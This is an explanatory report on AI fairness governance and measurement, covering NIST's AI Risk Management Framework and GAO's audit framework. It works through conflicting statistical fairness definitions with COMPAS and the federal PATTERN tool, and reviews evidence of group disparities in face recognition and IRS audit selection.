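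The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. Before anyone builds the fraud model, the benefits agency sets up an inventory of its AI systems, trains its staff and decides how much scrutiny each level of risk needs. Senior leaders accept responsibility for decisions about risk. The agency might make the head of its payments office answerable for wrongful freezes. If it buys the model, it also plans what to do when the vendor's product fails.

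In the map function, the agency describes the setting in which the model will work. Staff write down its purpose, its users, the laws that apply and the likely harm from its errors, financial or otherwise. They should draw on experience with similar systems and on comments from people outside the agency. A tenants' group, for example, might point out that a 30-day freeze can lead to an eviction. Staff also record the agency's risk tolerance, such as a rule that no group's false positive rate may be more than 1.5 times another's. They then have enough information for a first decision on whether to build the model.

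Under the Measure function, staff choose metrics and test the model before release and regularly afterwards. People who did not build the model should take part in the regular assessments. For the fraud model, the testers would produce the table of errors and find that group B's false positive rate is twice group A's, which exceeds the agency's limit of 1.5. NIST also asks organisations to record any risk they cannot measure, which here would include fraud that nobody has investigated.

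In the Manage function, the agency acts on the results. NIST lists four possible responses to a serious risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. The agency could mitigate the harm by having an investigator review each flagged claim before any payment stops. It could transfer some of the cost by making the vendor pay for wrongful freezes, or avoid the risk by dropping the model and checking claims against payroll records. It could also accept the gap. Whatever it chooses, it should document the remaining risk, let claimants appeal, keep a way to switch the model off and inform affected communities about errors.

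### Where the fairness test has no pass mark

Under MEASURE 2.11, the fairness test, an agency evaluates the "fairness and bias" it identified during mapping and documents the results. An agency that finds a twofold gap and records the figure has completed both steps, even if it does nothing to reduce the gap.

The safety outcome, MEASURE 2.6, is stricter than the fairness outcome, MEASURE 2.11. It requires the agency to demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk does not exceed the agency's tolerance. NIST could have set the same condition for fairness and still let each organisation choose its own limit. A careful agency would apply its general risk tolerance to fairness anyway, as the 1.5 limit in the example does, but a less careful one could point out that MEASURE 2.11 does not require this.

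NIST also leaves the choice of metric open. The agency testing the model could measure only the false negative rate, which is the same in both groups, and report no gap. Statisticians have proposed several other definitions of fairness, and a model often cannot satisfy all of them at once.

A profile, NIST's term for a version of the framework adapted to a particular use or sector, can supply the missing number. NIST gives hiring and fair housing as possible examples. An organisation can also write one profile of its current practice and another of its target, then plan how to get from one to the other. The benefits agency's current profile might record that nobody counts errors by group, and its target profile might call for a count every three months and a maximum ratio of 1.5. But profiles are voluntary, and NIST prescribes no template for them.

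### GAO's framework for auditors

GAO published its framework in June 2021, a year and a half before NIST's. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) draws on a forum of experts from government, industry and nonprofit groups, and groups 31 key practices under governance, data, performance and monitoring. The practices cover mostly the same topics as NIST's outcomes. The main difference is that GAO adds questions to ask about each practice, procedures for auditors and types of evidence to collect.

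Taka Ariga, then GAO's chief data scientist, described GAO's AI accountability framework in AFCEA's *Federal AI Framework Aims at Accountability, Responsibility* as the first report to take many of the aspirations for AI "down to the practices, procedures and questions level". For example, a benefits agency official who tells an auditor that a fraud model is fair would have to show how the agency determined that.

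Two of the practices deal directly with bias. Under practice 2.7, an agency assesses whether the data in its running system are reliable, representative, and free of biases or inequities. Under practice 3.8, it identifies biases and inequities that result from the system itself. An auditor of the fraud model might first check where the old claims came from, then the test results for each group, and then whether the agency responded when the pattern of claims changed.

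GAO sets no maximum gap between groups either, but it expects agencies to define performance metrics that are "precise, consistent, and reproducible". An auditor could therefore fault an agency whose only standard was that the model should treat people fairly. An agency that allowed a false positive ratio of 3 would have a precise standard, and the fraud model would pass. The auditor could object to such a lax limit only on grounds outside the framework, such as a civil rights law. The framework allows such an objection because it also expects agencies to ensure that their systems comply with the law.

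Auditors also need access to the AI systems they review, but GAO warns that such a system can be a "black box", either because its workings are hard to understand or because the vendor keeps them secret. Participants in the forum therefore wanted agencies to give outside assessors the test results, a log of changes and a copy of the model or its code. An agency may be unable to do so if its contract doesn't give it a right to those materials.

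In Senate testimony, Ariga (2023) argued that robust and independent audits are important for meeting federal goals for responsible AI. Unlike NIST, GAO can choose an agency, demand its records and publish what it finds, as it has done in several audits of federal AI. It cannot order the agency to change anything.

### The revision since July 2025

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NIST repeats this instruction in a notice on its online edition, *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*. In August 2026, the notice still described the revised version as in progress.

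NIST's 2023 framework refers to DEI in several places. GOVERN 3 opens with "Workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes are prioritized", and NIST still had that wording online in July 2026. MAP 1.2 calls for demographic diversity among the people who study a system's context, and an appendix lists DEI experts among those who help design AI. The framework's main text never uses the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although MEASURE 2.12 covers the environmental impact of AI. The generative AI profile that NIST added in July 2024 does mention misinformation.

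The revision's effect on fairness depends on how broadly NIST reads the instruction. GOVERN 3 is mostly about who sits on the team, and the fairness test in MEASURE 2.11 does not mention diversity, equity or inclusion. NIST could therefore delete the phrase from GOVERN 3 without changing the test, and the benefits agency would still have to compare its error rates if it followed the framework. But NIST's explanation of fairness begins with "equality and equity", so an editor searching for "equity" would also find the passage that explains what the test means by fairness. If NIST regarded any comparison between racial groups as DEI, it would remove the test as well.

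In January 2025, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) page directed readers to a State Department profile on AI and human rights, but that reference was gone by June 2026. NIST kept Special Publication 1270 available, and its research page, *Identifying & Managing Harmful Bias in AI*, was still online in May 2026.

NIST's new work since the Action Plan has mostly concerned security, reliability and the testing of advanced models:

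- **Cybersecurity.** NIST published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile.
- **Critical infrastructure.** On 7 April 2026, Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, outlined a profile for AI in essential services. The sectors include energy, water and transportation, according to ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026).
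- **Model performance.** In July 2026 NIST announced a platform that will grade models in selected areas on data reserved for the purpose, as Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported.
- **Incidents.** On 2 November 2026 NIST released a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists cyberattacks on AI systems among the incidents it covers, as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.
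- **Uplift.** On 24 November 2026 NIST invited comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft on measuring how much access to a model increases what people can do.

The last two titles use "SI" because of President Trump's September 2026 order. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that the order left existing legal definitions of AI unchanged for the time being.

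Some of this work could help with the fraud model. For example, an incident-reporting procedure might cover a software fault that froze thousands of honest claims. But none of these projects focuses mainly on unequal treatment, as Special Publication 1270 did.

### Paperwork and evidence of use

A voluntary framework can easily turn into paperwork, and NIST's is more prone to this than most because about half of its 72 outcomes include an instruction to document something. The benefits agency could write its purpose statement, list its risks and tabulate its errors, then accept the twofold gap and freeze the same payments as before.

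In 2023, NIST warned that using its AI Risk Management Framework alone would not give an organisation the right incentives, and that senior leaders had to be committed to the process. It left future evaluations to determine whether the framework makes AI systems more trustworthy.

Lawmakers and officials have built on NIST's framework, which is the best evidence of its influence. Biden used it for OMB's minimum practices, the Defense Department used it for its toolkit, and some states have given companies a legal reason to follow it. The original 2024 version of Colorado's AI Act offered a defense to a company that found and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework such as NIST's. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 has a similar defense for companies that discover a violation through internal review and substantially comply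 with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework.

These examples show that ignoring the framework can have consequences, but not that the framework has made any system fairer. The state defenses reward companies for following a process, so they could even encourage companies to produce paperwork without making their systems fairer. They also give NIST's revision more weight than a change to voluntary guidance would normally have. Texas law refers to the most recent version of the generative AI profile, so if federal officials rewrite that profile, they also change what a company in Texas can rely on in court.

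Documents are more useful when someone outside the organisation reads them. NIST publishes its framework, so a claimant's lawyer can ask a benefits agency which parts it followed. In August 2026 the White House finalised a separate voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had not released the framework by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount*.

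Oversight is stronger in banking. In November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners to use in evaluating banks' AI. It covers uses including fraud detection, and the items to examine include testing, documentation and internal audit (OCC, 2026). A bank that runs a fraud model can therefore expect a government examiner to ask how it works, while the benefits agency can expect this only if GAO or its own inspector general decides to audit it.

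## Statistical definitions of fairness and why they conflict

NIST leaves each agency to choose a measure of fairness, and the choice can change the result. The invented fraud model passes if the measure is the false negative rate but fails if it is the false positive rate. Better engineering may not remove this conflict. Researchers showed in 2016 that when two groups have different base rates, a model that makes mistakes will generally fail at least one of several reasonable tests of fairness. The Justice Department has faced this problem with PATTERN, a tool that affects how soon federal prisoners can go home.

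### Measures of fairness

Analysts can calculate four common measures from the fraud model's counts. In the formulas below, TP stands for true positives (frauds the model flags), TN for true negatives (honest claims it does not flag), and FP and FN for false positives and false negatives.

| Measure | What must be equal across groups | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all claims that the model flags | (TP + FP) / all claims | 13.5% | 26% |
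| Equal false positive rates | The share of honest claims that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 10% | 20% |
| Equal false negative rates | The share of frauds that it misses | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| Equal predictive value | The share of flagged claims that are fraudulent | TP / (TP + FP) | 30% | 31% |

The last of these shares is the positive predictive value (PPV). An investigator who reviews flagged files would think the model fair, since about three in ten of them involve fraud, whichever group the claimant belongs to.

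Demographic parity does not measure whether the flags are correct. The agency could achieve it by flagging another 125 claims from group A at random, which would help nobody. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the measure well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime. The four-fifths rule in employment law is a loose version of demographic parity.

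Calibration concerns the whole range of scores, while the four measures in the table depend on where the agency sets its threshold. If Y = 1 means that a claim is fraudulent and S is its score, then a calibrated model satisfies

P(Y = 1 | S = s, group A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, group B)

for every score s. In words, a score of 75 means the same chance of fraud in both groups. A calibrated model can still have unequal predictive values. Suppose a score of 75 means a 25% chance of fraud and a score of 95 means a 60% chance, whoever the claimant is. If most flagged claims in group A score 95 and most in group B score 75, a flag in group A will be right far more often.

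Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. It requires that

|S(x) − S(y)| ≤ L × d(x, y)

for any two people x and y, where d is the distance between them in respects that matter to the decision and L is a fixed number. People in similar circumstances must therefore get similar scores. The trouble is that somebody has to define d. Two claimants may earn the same amount in a year, one in monthly wages and the other in two seasonal payments, and the formula does not settle whether they are alike. Individual fairness can also clash with the group measures. If the agency raised the threshold for group B from 70 to 80 to cut its false positives, two claimants with identical scores of 75 would get different treatment.

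### The COMPAS dispute

The modern argument over these measures began with COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores in Broward County, Florida, and concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it rated Black defendants low risk about half as often as white defendants.

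Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both races. A separate research group found that the scores were calibrated. Some critics also objected that ProPublica had counted too many people as high risk by setting the cutoff at 4 on a ten-point scale, and that 7 would have been more suitable.

Chouldechova reanalyzed the records of 6,150 of these defendants and found that both sides had their facts right. COMPAS was roughly calibrated and had equal predictive value at any cutoff of 4 or higher, but its error rates were unequal across the whole range of cutoffs, including 7. She traced the conflict to the difference in base rates, as 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants in the data reoffended within two years.

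### Chouldechova's identity

Her argument needs only a little algebra. Take a group of N people with base rate p. The number who have the outcome is pN, and the model catches all of them except the share it misses:

TP = pN × (1 − FNR)

Of the people it flags, a share PPV have the outcome and a share 1 − PPV do not. For each true positive there are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives:

FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV

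The false positive rate is FP divided by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome. Substituting the first two equations gives

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same false negative rate but different base rates, the first factor differs and the other two do not. The false positive rates then cannot match. Here is an example with a PPV of 80% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups:

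| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With the outcome (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| With the outcome and flagged | 400 | 160 |
| All flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Without the outcome and flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Without the outcome | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In both groups, one flag in five is wrong. But group C has more flags, and 100 of the 500 people in it who should not have been flagged were flagged, compared with 40 of 800 in group D.

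Any attempt to equalise the false positive rates makes the groups unequal on another measure. The developer could lower the rate in group C to 5% and keep the PPV at 80%, but the model would then catch only 100 of the 500 people with the outcome instead of 400. The developer could instead raise the rate in group D to 20% by flagging 120 more people who do not have the outcome. That would harm those people without helping anyone in group C, and only half the flags in group D would be right. The remaining option is a better model. If it still caught 400 people in group C but wrongly flagged only 25, the false positive rate there would fall to 5%. However, the PPV in group C would rise to 94%, so flags would be right more often there than in group D.

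The identity has a loophole for a tool that never flags anyone wrongly, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

### The Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan theorem

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, without any threshold. They set three conditions:

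- Within each group, of the people who get a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly, giving everyone the correct score of 0 or 1.

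The reason takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, and y the average score of people with it. The first condition makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

p = p × y + (1 − p) × x

which rearranges to

x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0, meaning perfect prediction. Otherwise, at least one condition must fail. For example, if the base rates are 50% and 20%, and people with the outcome average a score of 0.8 in both groups, people without it must average 0.2 in the first group and 0.05 in the second.

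This proof holds however the scores were produced. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human judges and officials, so an agency cannot avoid the conflict by giving up its software.

### PATTERN in federal prisons

In the First Step Act of 2018, Congress told the Justice Department to assess every federal prisoner's risk of returning to crime. The department's research agency, the National Institute of Justice, developed the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs (PATTERN) for this purpose in 2019. It rates each person's risk as minimum, low, medium or high.

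The rating affects when people leave prison. *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 GAO audit, explains that eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days they remain in good standing with the program. They can use the credits to start supervised release early or to move to home confinement or a residential reentry center. Prisoners who stay at minimum or low risk over two consecutive assessments earn 15 days instead of 10, a difference of 60 days of credit over 360 days. People at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before the Bureau of Prisons will apply their credits.

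PATTERN is a points system simple enough to work out by hand. On the general scale for men, a 28-year-old with a high school diploma, five criminal history points, an untreated drug problem and nothing else on his record that counts gets 28 points for his age, 16 for his criminal history and −2 for the diploma. His total of 42 puts him in the medium-risk band (40 to 54). Completing two prison programs would take off 6 points, and turning 30 would take off 7. Either would make him low risk. A 30-year-old can therefore get a better rating than an otherwise identical 29-year-old, which is hard to reconcile with individual fairness.

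Race is not among the 15 items. Men and women have separate scales, and each sex has one for any new arrest and another for violent crime. A prisoner earns the extra credits only with a minimum or low rating on both scales.

The act requires the department to test the tool for racial and ethnic neutrality. The latest results are in the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). The institute's consultants calculated scores for 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019, before PATTERN came into use, and then checked who was arrested again or returned to federal custody within three years. They counted arrests for drunk driving but not for other traffic offenses.

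The scores carry real information. If one picks at random a man who had a new arrest and a man who did not, the first had the higher score 77.5% of the time. On the general scales, the results for each group were as follows, with a medium or high rating counted as a flag:

| Group | New arrest or return (base rate) | Flagged | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
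| White men | 43% | 38% | 72% | 19% | 37% |
| Black men | 50% | 59% | 66% | 41% | 23% |
| Hispanic men | 42% | 39% | 66% | 23% | 39% |
| Native American men | 72% | 65% | 83% | 41% | 25% |
| Asian men | 28% | 26% | 67% | 12% | 37% |
| White women | 34% | 20% | 63% | 11% | 64% |
| Black women | 27% | 21% | 54% | 13% | 57% |
| Hispanic women | 28% | 15% | 57% | 9% | 69% |
| Native American women | 55% | 25% | 80% | 11% | 64% |

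Among men with no new arrest, PATTERN wrongly flagged 41% of Black men and 19% of white men. Across all races, it wrongly flagged 29% of men and 11% of women with no new arrest. It missed 64% of the women who had a new arrest but only 30% of the men. Figures for the smaller groups are less certain, since the sample had only 248 Native American women, and its 96 Asian women were too few to include here.

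PATTERN is not calibrated by race either. Among men rated medium risk, 55% of Black men were rearrested, compared with 63% of white men and 78% of Native American men. Native American men rated low risk were rearrested at a rate of 56%, about the same as Black men rated medium risk, but could earn more credits.

The consultants measured this with a regression that compares people from different groups who have the same score. On the general scale, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely, so PATTERN overstated their risk relative to white men's. It understated Native American men's risk by 12.5 points. Among women, it overstated risk by 7.9 points for Black women and 4.4 points for Hispanic women, and understated it by 11.1 points for Native American women.

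On the violent scale for men, the measures contradict each other. PATTERN wrongly flagged 47% of Black men and 29% of white men, which suggests that it is harsh on Black men. But at the same score, Black men were 4.9 points more likely than white men to have a new arrest for violence, which suggests that it is lenient toward them. An official who wanted to correct the scale for race would first have to choose a measure, because the two imply opposite corrections.

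### Changes to PATTERN

Early versions also contained mistakes. National Public Radio found errors that had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong risk category, according to NCJA's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*. The department's own review in January 2021 found discrepancies in how the tool scored and coded its items. The consultants rebuilt the tool with corrected data, as the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) describes, and version 1.3 came into use in May 2022. The department said the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias.

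The attorney general also moved the boundaries between risk levels on the general scales in April 2022, which the National Institute of Justice credits with reducing the tool's racial impact. Moving a boundary changes how many people in each group the tool flags, but it doesn't correct the overprediction, because the same score still corresponds to a different chance of arrest for Black and white prisoners.

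The overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points among those released in fiscal year 2018 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019. It also grew for Black men, but shrank for Hispanic men from about 6 points to just over 4. The department has looked at changing the inputs, the statistical model and the definition of recidivism. In September 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to find out whether it could measure recidivism by new convictions instead of new arrests. Greg Ridgeway, a statistician from the University of Pennsylvania, joined the review team that year.

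As of January 2026, none of this had produced a version newer than 1.3, according to GAO. Officials told GAO that they had not found an ideal solution and that it was too soon to know whether conviction data would be usable. GAO concluded that the department had validated the tool every year as the law requires, although the latest review dated from August 2024. The next review is to cover the first people who had PATTERN scores while in prison. The department's duty to report to Congress each year on its work under the act lapsed in 2025, and GAO recommended that Congress consider extending it.

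*Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025), a journal article that tests the tool, is not an independent check on the department's figures, because Ryan Labrecque and Rhys Hester were also among the consultants behind the official reviews.

The ratings still differ by race. At the end of 2024, 59% of Black prisoners and 35% of white prisoners had a medium or high rating, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Federal Prisoner Statistics Collected Under the First Step Act, 2025* (2026). These figures show a lack of demographic parity, but by themselves they do not measure accuracy. In September 2026 the Federal Bureau of Prisons (2026) announced an office to run its First Step Act work. The office's listed duties include calculating time credits but not revising PATTERN.

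### Approximate fairness

The impossibility results rule out exact equality, which hardly anyone needs. An agency might be content if no group's false positive rate exceeded another's by more than half, the limit the benefits agency set earlier. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that even coming close to meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect predictions. Their theorem doesn't show whether a particular pair of base rates is close enough, but an official can work that out from Chouldechova's identity. When PPV and false negative rates are equal, the ratio between two groups' false positive rates is the ratio between their values of p/(1 − p).

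| System | Base rates | Forced ratio of false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Groups C and D | 50% and 20% | 4.0 |
| Fraud model | 10% and 5% | 2.1 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | 51% and 39% | 1.6 |
| PATTERN, Black and white men | 50% and 43% | 1.3 |

The objection fails for the first two, narrowly fails for COMPAS and succeeds for PATTERN. With a limit of 1.5, it would be mathematically possible for the Justice Department to have equal predictive value, equal false negative rates and acceptably similar false positive rates for Black and white men.

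In its 2024 review, the National Institute of Justice appeals to the impossibility results and quotes other researchers' view that gaps in false positive rates often reflect the underlying populations more than bias. For PATTERN, the populations account for only part of the gap. The false positive rate is 19% for white men and 41% for Black men. If the tool had the same PPV and false negative rate for both groups as it has for white men, the difference in base rates would have raised the rate for Black men to only 25%.

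The lower false negative rate for Black men can be explained as a normal result of applying one cutoff to a group with more high scores. Their lower PPV is harder to explain this way, because a group with a higher base rate would usually have a higher PPV under a calibrated score.

The defense fails completely for women. Black women had a lower base rate than white women, so with equal PPV and false negative rates they would also have had a lower false positive rate, about 8%. Their actual rate was 13%, compared with 11% for white women.

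Closing these gaps may still be difficult. PATTERN ranks white men more accurately than Black men, so the department might need better data before it could equalize both PPV and false negative rates between the two groups. Correcting the score for race would reduce the overprediction, but discrimination law limits such corrections.

### Arrests as a measure of crime

PATTERN predicts arrests, and the data used to judge COMPAS also recorded arrests. An arrest depends on what police do as well as on what the person does. Suppose that 400 people in each of two groups of 1,000 commit a new crime, and that police arrest half of them in one group and three quarters in the other. The base rates in the data will be 20% and 30%. A tool with equal PPV and equal false negative rates must then have a false positive rate 1.7 times as high in the more heavily policed group, even though both groups offend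 at the same rate. The conflict between the measures here comes from using arrests to stand for new crimes, one form of a wider problem with biased records.

The theorems still hold despite the objection, because they apply to any outcome an analyst can count. But the objection undermines the use of base rates as an excuse, which assumes that a difference in arrests is a difference in conduct. The National Institute of Justice accepts the concern about arrest data and warns that it is often difficult or impossible to tell a real difference between groups from systemic bias. Switching to convictions would help with arrests that don't end in conviction, but not with crimes that police never discovered, since these produce no convictions either.

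If police arrest Black people more readily than white people for the same conduct, the general scale is even less fair than the official figures indicate. The consultants found that Black men had fewer new arrests than white men with the same score. Correcting for heavier policing would lower Black men's figure further and widen the overprediction beyond 6.6 points. On the violent scale, the same correction could shrink or reverse the measured understatement of Black men's risk.

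### Politics and the choice of measure

Different measures of fairness protect different people. Equal false positive rates protect prisoners who would not reoffend, while the false negative rate matters most to possible victims. Equal predictive value and calibration help officials who must act on a rating. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one", and Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend one definition over another. On this view, a statistician who picks a measure makes a political decision that nobody has authorized them to make.

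Congress largely made that decision for PATTERN. The First Step Act directs the Justice Department to compare recidivism rates among prisoners with similar classifications, which is a test of calibration. The department must also ensure that any disparities "are reduced to the greatest extent possible". A legislator who cared more about false positives could try to amend the act. The benefits agency has no such instruction, so its own staff would make the decision.

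How a score is used also narrows the choice of fairness definition. Chouldechova shows that when a high-risk rating brings a harsher penalty, the average gap in penalties between two groups is the size of the penalty multiplied by the gap in how often they get the rating. In PATTERN, the penalty is the loss of 5 days of credit every 30 days. If the general scale alone decided who lost credit, then among eligible men who would stay out of trouble, Black men would lose about 1.1 more days a month, on average, than white men. That gives prisoners a strong reason to care about false positive rates. Where a high rating only brings extra help, as with some tools that probation officers use, a false positive does less harm and a missed case does more.

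Sometimes the choice of fairness measure hardly matters. On PATTERN's general scale for women, Black women have a lower PPV and a higher false positive rate than white women, and the scale overstates their risk at a given score. Of the measures that bear on accuracy, only the false negative rate favors them. The scale therefore treats Black women worse whichever of the other three is used to test fairness.

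## Evidence of unequal treatment

PATTERN ranks white men more accurately than Black men, and it predicts arrests rather than crimes because nobody can count crimes directly. Researchers have found both problems in other systems. Face recognition software makes far more mistakes about some groups than others, and the choice of what to predict put Black people at a disadvantage in models used for tax audits and extra medical care. Language models can respond differently to a résumé depending on the name on it, and the people who check a system's output have biases of their own.

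### Face recognition errors by group

A face recognition algorithm turns a photo into a list of numbers that describes the face, compares it with the list from another photo and produces a similarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system reports a match. A false positive is a match between photos of different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person.

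*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers for NIST. It used 18.27 million photos of 8.49 million people from US mugshots, applications for immigration benefits, visa applications and border crossings. Only the mugshots had race labels. For the other photos, the team compared people by country of birth, using 24 countries that have had little long-distance immigration.

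False positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration applications, false positives were most common for people born in West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and least common for people born in Eastern Europe. On the mugshots, they were most common for American Indians and also common for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false positives as men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults.

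Several algorithms developed in China had low false positive rates for East Asian faces, so a developer's training photos probably affect which faces its algorithm can tell apart. The team did not investigate causes.

In an earlier study, *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found high error rates for darker-skinned women in software that guesses a person's sex from one photo. People often cite the study as proof that face recognition is biased, but as Grother and colleagues point out, deciding whether two photos show the same person is a different task.

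The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents vendors, stressed that only four of 116 algorithms had a false match rate above 1% for any group in NIST's mugshot tests. This is a fair point, since two groups' error rates can differ a hundredfold and both still be very low. But even a very low error rate can do harm when a system makes thousands of comparisons.

### One-to-one and one-to-many matching

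In one-to-one matching, the system compares a person with a single stored photo, as when someone unlocks a phone. A false negative is usually a nuisance, because the person can try again. A false positive lets in an impostor, so the owner of the phone or building bears most of the risk.

In one-to-many matching, the system searches for a face in a whole database, as when police look for a suspect. A false positive can then lead officers to an innocent person. It is also more likely, because each search involves many comparisons. If the software compares the photo with N people separately, and has a probability f of wrongly matching any one of them, the chance of at least one false match is

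1 − (1 − f)^N

Suppose the database holds 1,000 people. If f is 1 in 100,000 for one group, a search for someone who is not in the database has a 1% chance of producing a false match. If f is 1 in 1,000 for another group, the chance is 63%. Both values of f are far below the 1% mark that the industry association used.

The formula assumes that f is the same for everyone in the database. But the software most often confuses people of the same sex, age and origin, so false matches are most likely when the database contains many people who share those traits with the person in the photo. Some one-to-many algorithms also do more than run a series of separate comparisons. In 2019, Grother and colleagues detected no false positive gap in a few of them, including one from the French company Idemia. An agency therefore can't infer the fairness of a search system from one-to-one results and has to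 test the search itself.

### Face recognition since 2019

NIST now publishes group comparisons for each one-to-one algorithm in *FRTE Demographics*, last updated on 5 March 2025. For the false positive tables, testers set each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches 3 pairs in 100,000 overall. They then compare high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, age group and region of birth, and report how many times higher the false positive rate is for the worst group than for the best. NIST still warns that false positives can vary between groups even when the photos are good, for instance because the training data included too few people from one group.

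The 2019 ratios are nevertheless a poor guide to the systems agencies buy today. In slides covering 2017 to 2026, Patrick Grother shows broad and lasting accuracy gains in algorithms from one company, Rank One Computing, and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. More accurate algorithms make fewer mistakes of every kind, so the gaps between groups should usually shrink in absolute terms. Idemia claimed near-identical false match rates across groups in NIST's 2022 tests, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms*, but this is the company's own interpretation of the results for one algorithm.

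Good laboratory scores may also not hold in the field. The 2019 tests included no surveillance video or photos from the internet, and three of the four collections consisted mostly of well-lit portraits. False negatives depend heavily on image quality. Poor lighting can hide the features of a dark-skinned face, and a camera at the wrong height distorts the face of someone very tall or short. Black people had the lowest false negative rate of any race on mugshots, which police take with standard equipment, but on border photos, which are taken more hastily, the rate was generally higher for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Portrait tests are even less informative about photos taken in the street, such as those immigration officers take with the phone app Mobile Fortify.

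The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff confronted customers because of bad matches. Federal regulators barred the company from using the technology in its stores for five years and noted more false positives in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The paper also counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the US by March 2026. In one case, police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours over a carjacking, although the suspect in the video was not pregnant. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of searches and the number of mistakes that never came to light.

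### Tax audits and the choice of target

An accurate model can still treat groups unequally if its developers chose the wrong thing to predict. The most detailed federal evidence concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers. The EITC is refundable, so the government pays workers the difference when the credit exceeds the tax they owe.

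The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so Treasury economists and Stanford researchers worked together to estimate it after President Biden ordered agencies to assess racial equity in their programs (Stanford HAI, 2023). Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*.

They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from first name, surname and neighborhood. Suppose that 12% of all taxpayers are Black, so the odds before looking at a return are 12 to 88. The taxpayer's first name is four times as common among Black people as among others, the surname is twice as common, and Black people are three times as likely to live in that neighborhood. The new odds are

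(12/88) × 4 × 2 × 3 ≈ 3.3

which is a probability of about 77%. The multiplication assumes that names and neighborhood are unrelated among people of the same race. That is not quite true, but the results were similar when the team used neighborhood alone.

The researchers calculated the audit gap from these probabilities in two ways. In the weighted method, a return with a probability of 77% counts as 0.77 of a Black taxpayer's return and 0.23 of someone else's. Mixing the groups this way tends to understate the gap. In the regression method, they fitted a line relating audit rates to the probabilities and took the difference between its values at 0% and 100%. This tends to overstate the gap, because taxpayers with a higher estimated probability face more audits even within the same race. The researchers confirmed both tendencies with about 2.5 million North Carolina taxpayers whose race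 appeared in voter records, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates.

The weighted method gave IRS audit rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a ratio of 2.9. The regression method gave a ratio of 4.7. The team found similar gaps in four other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

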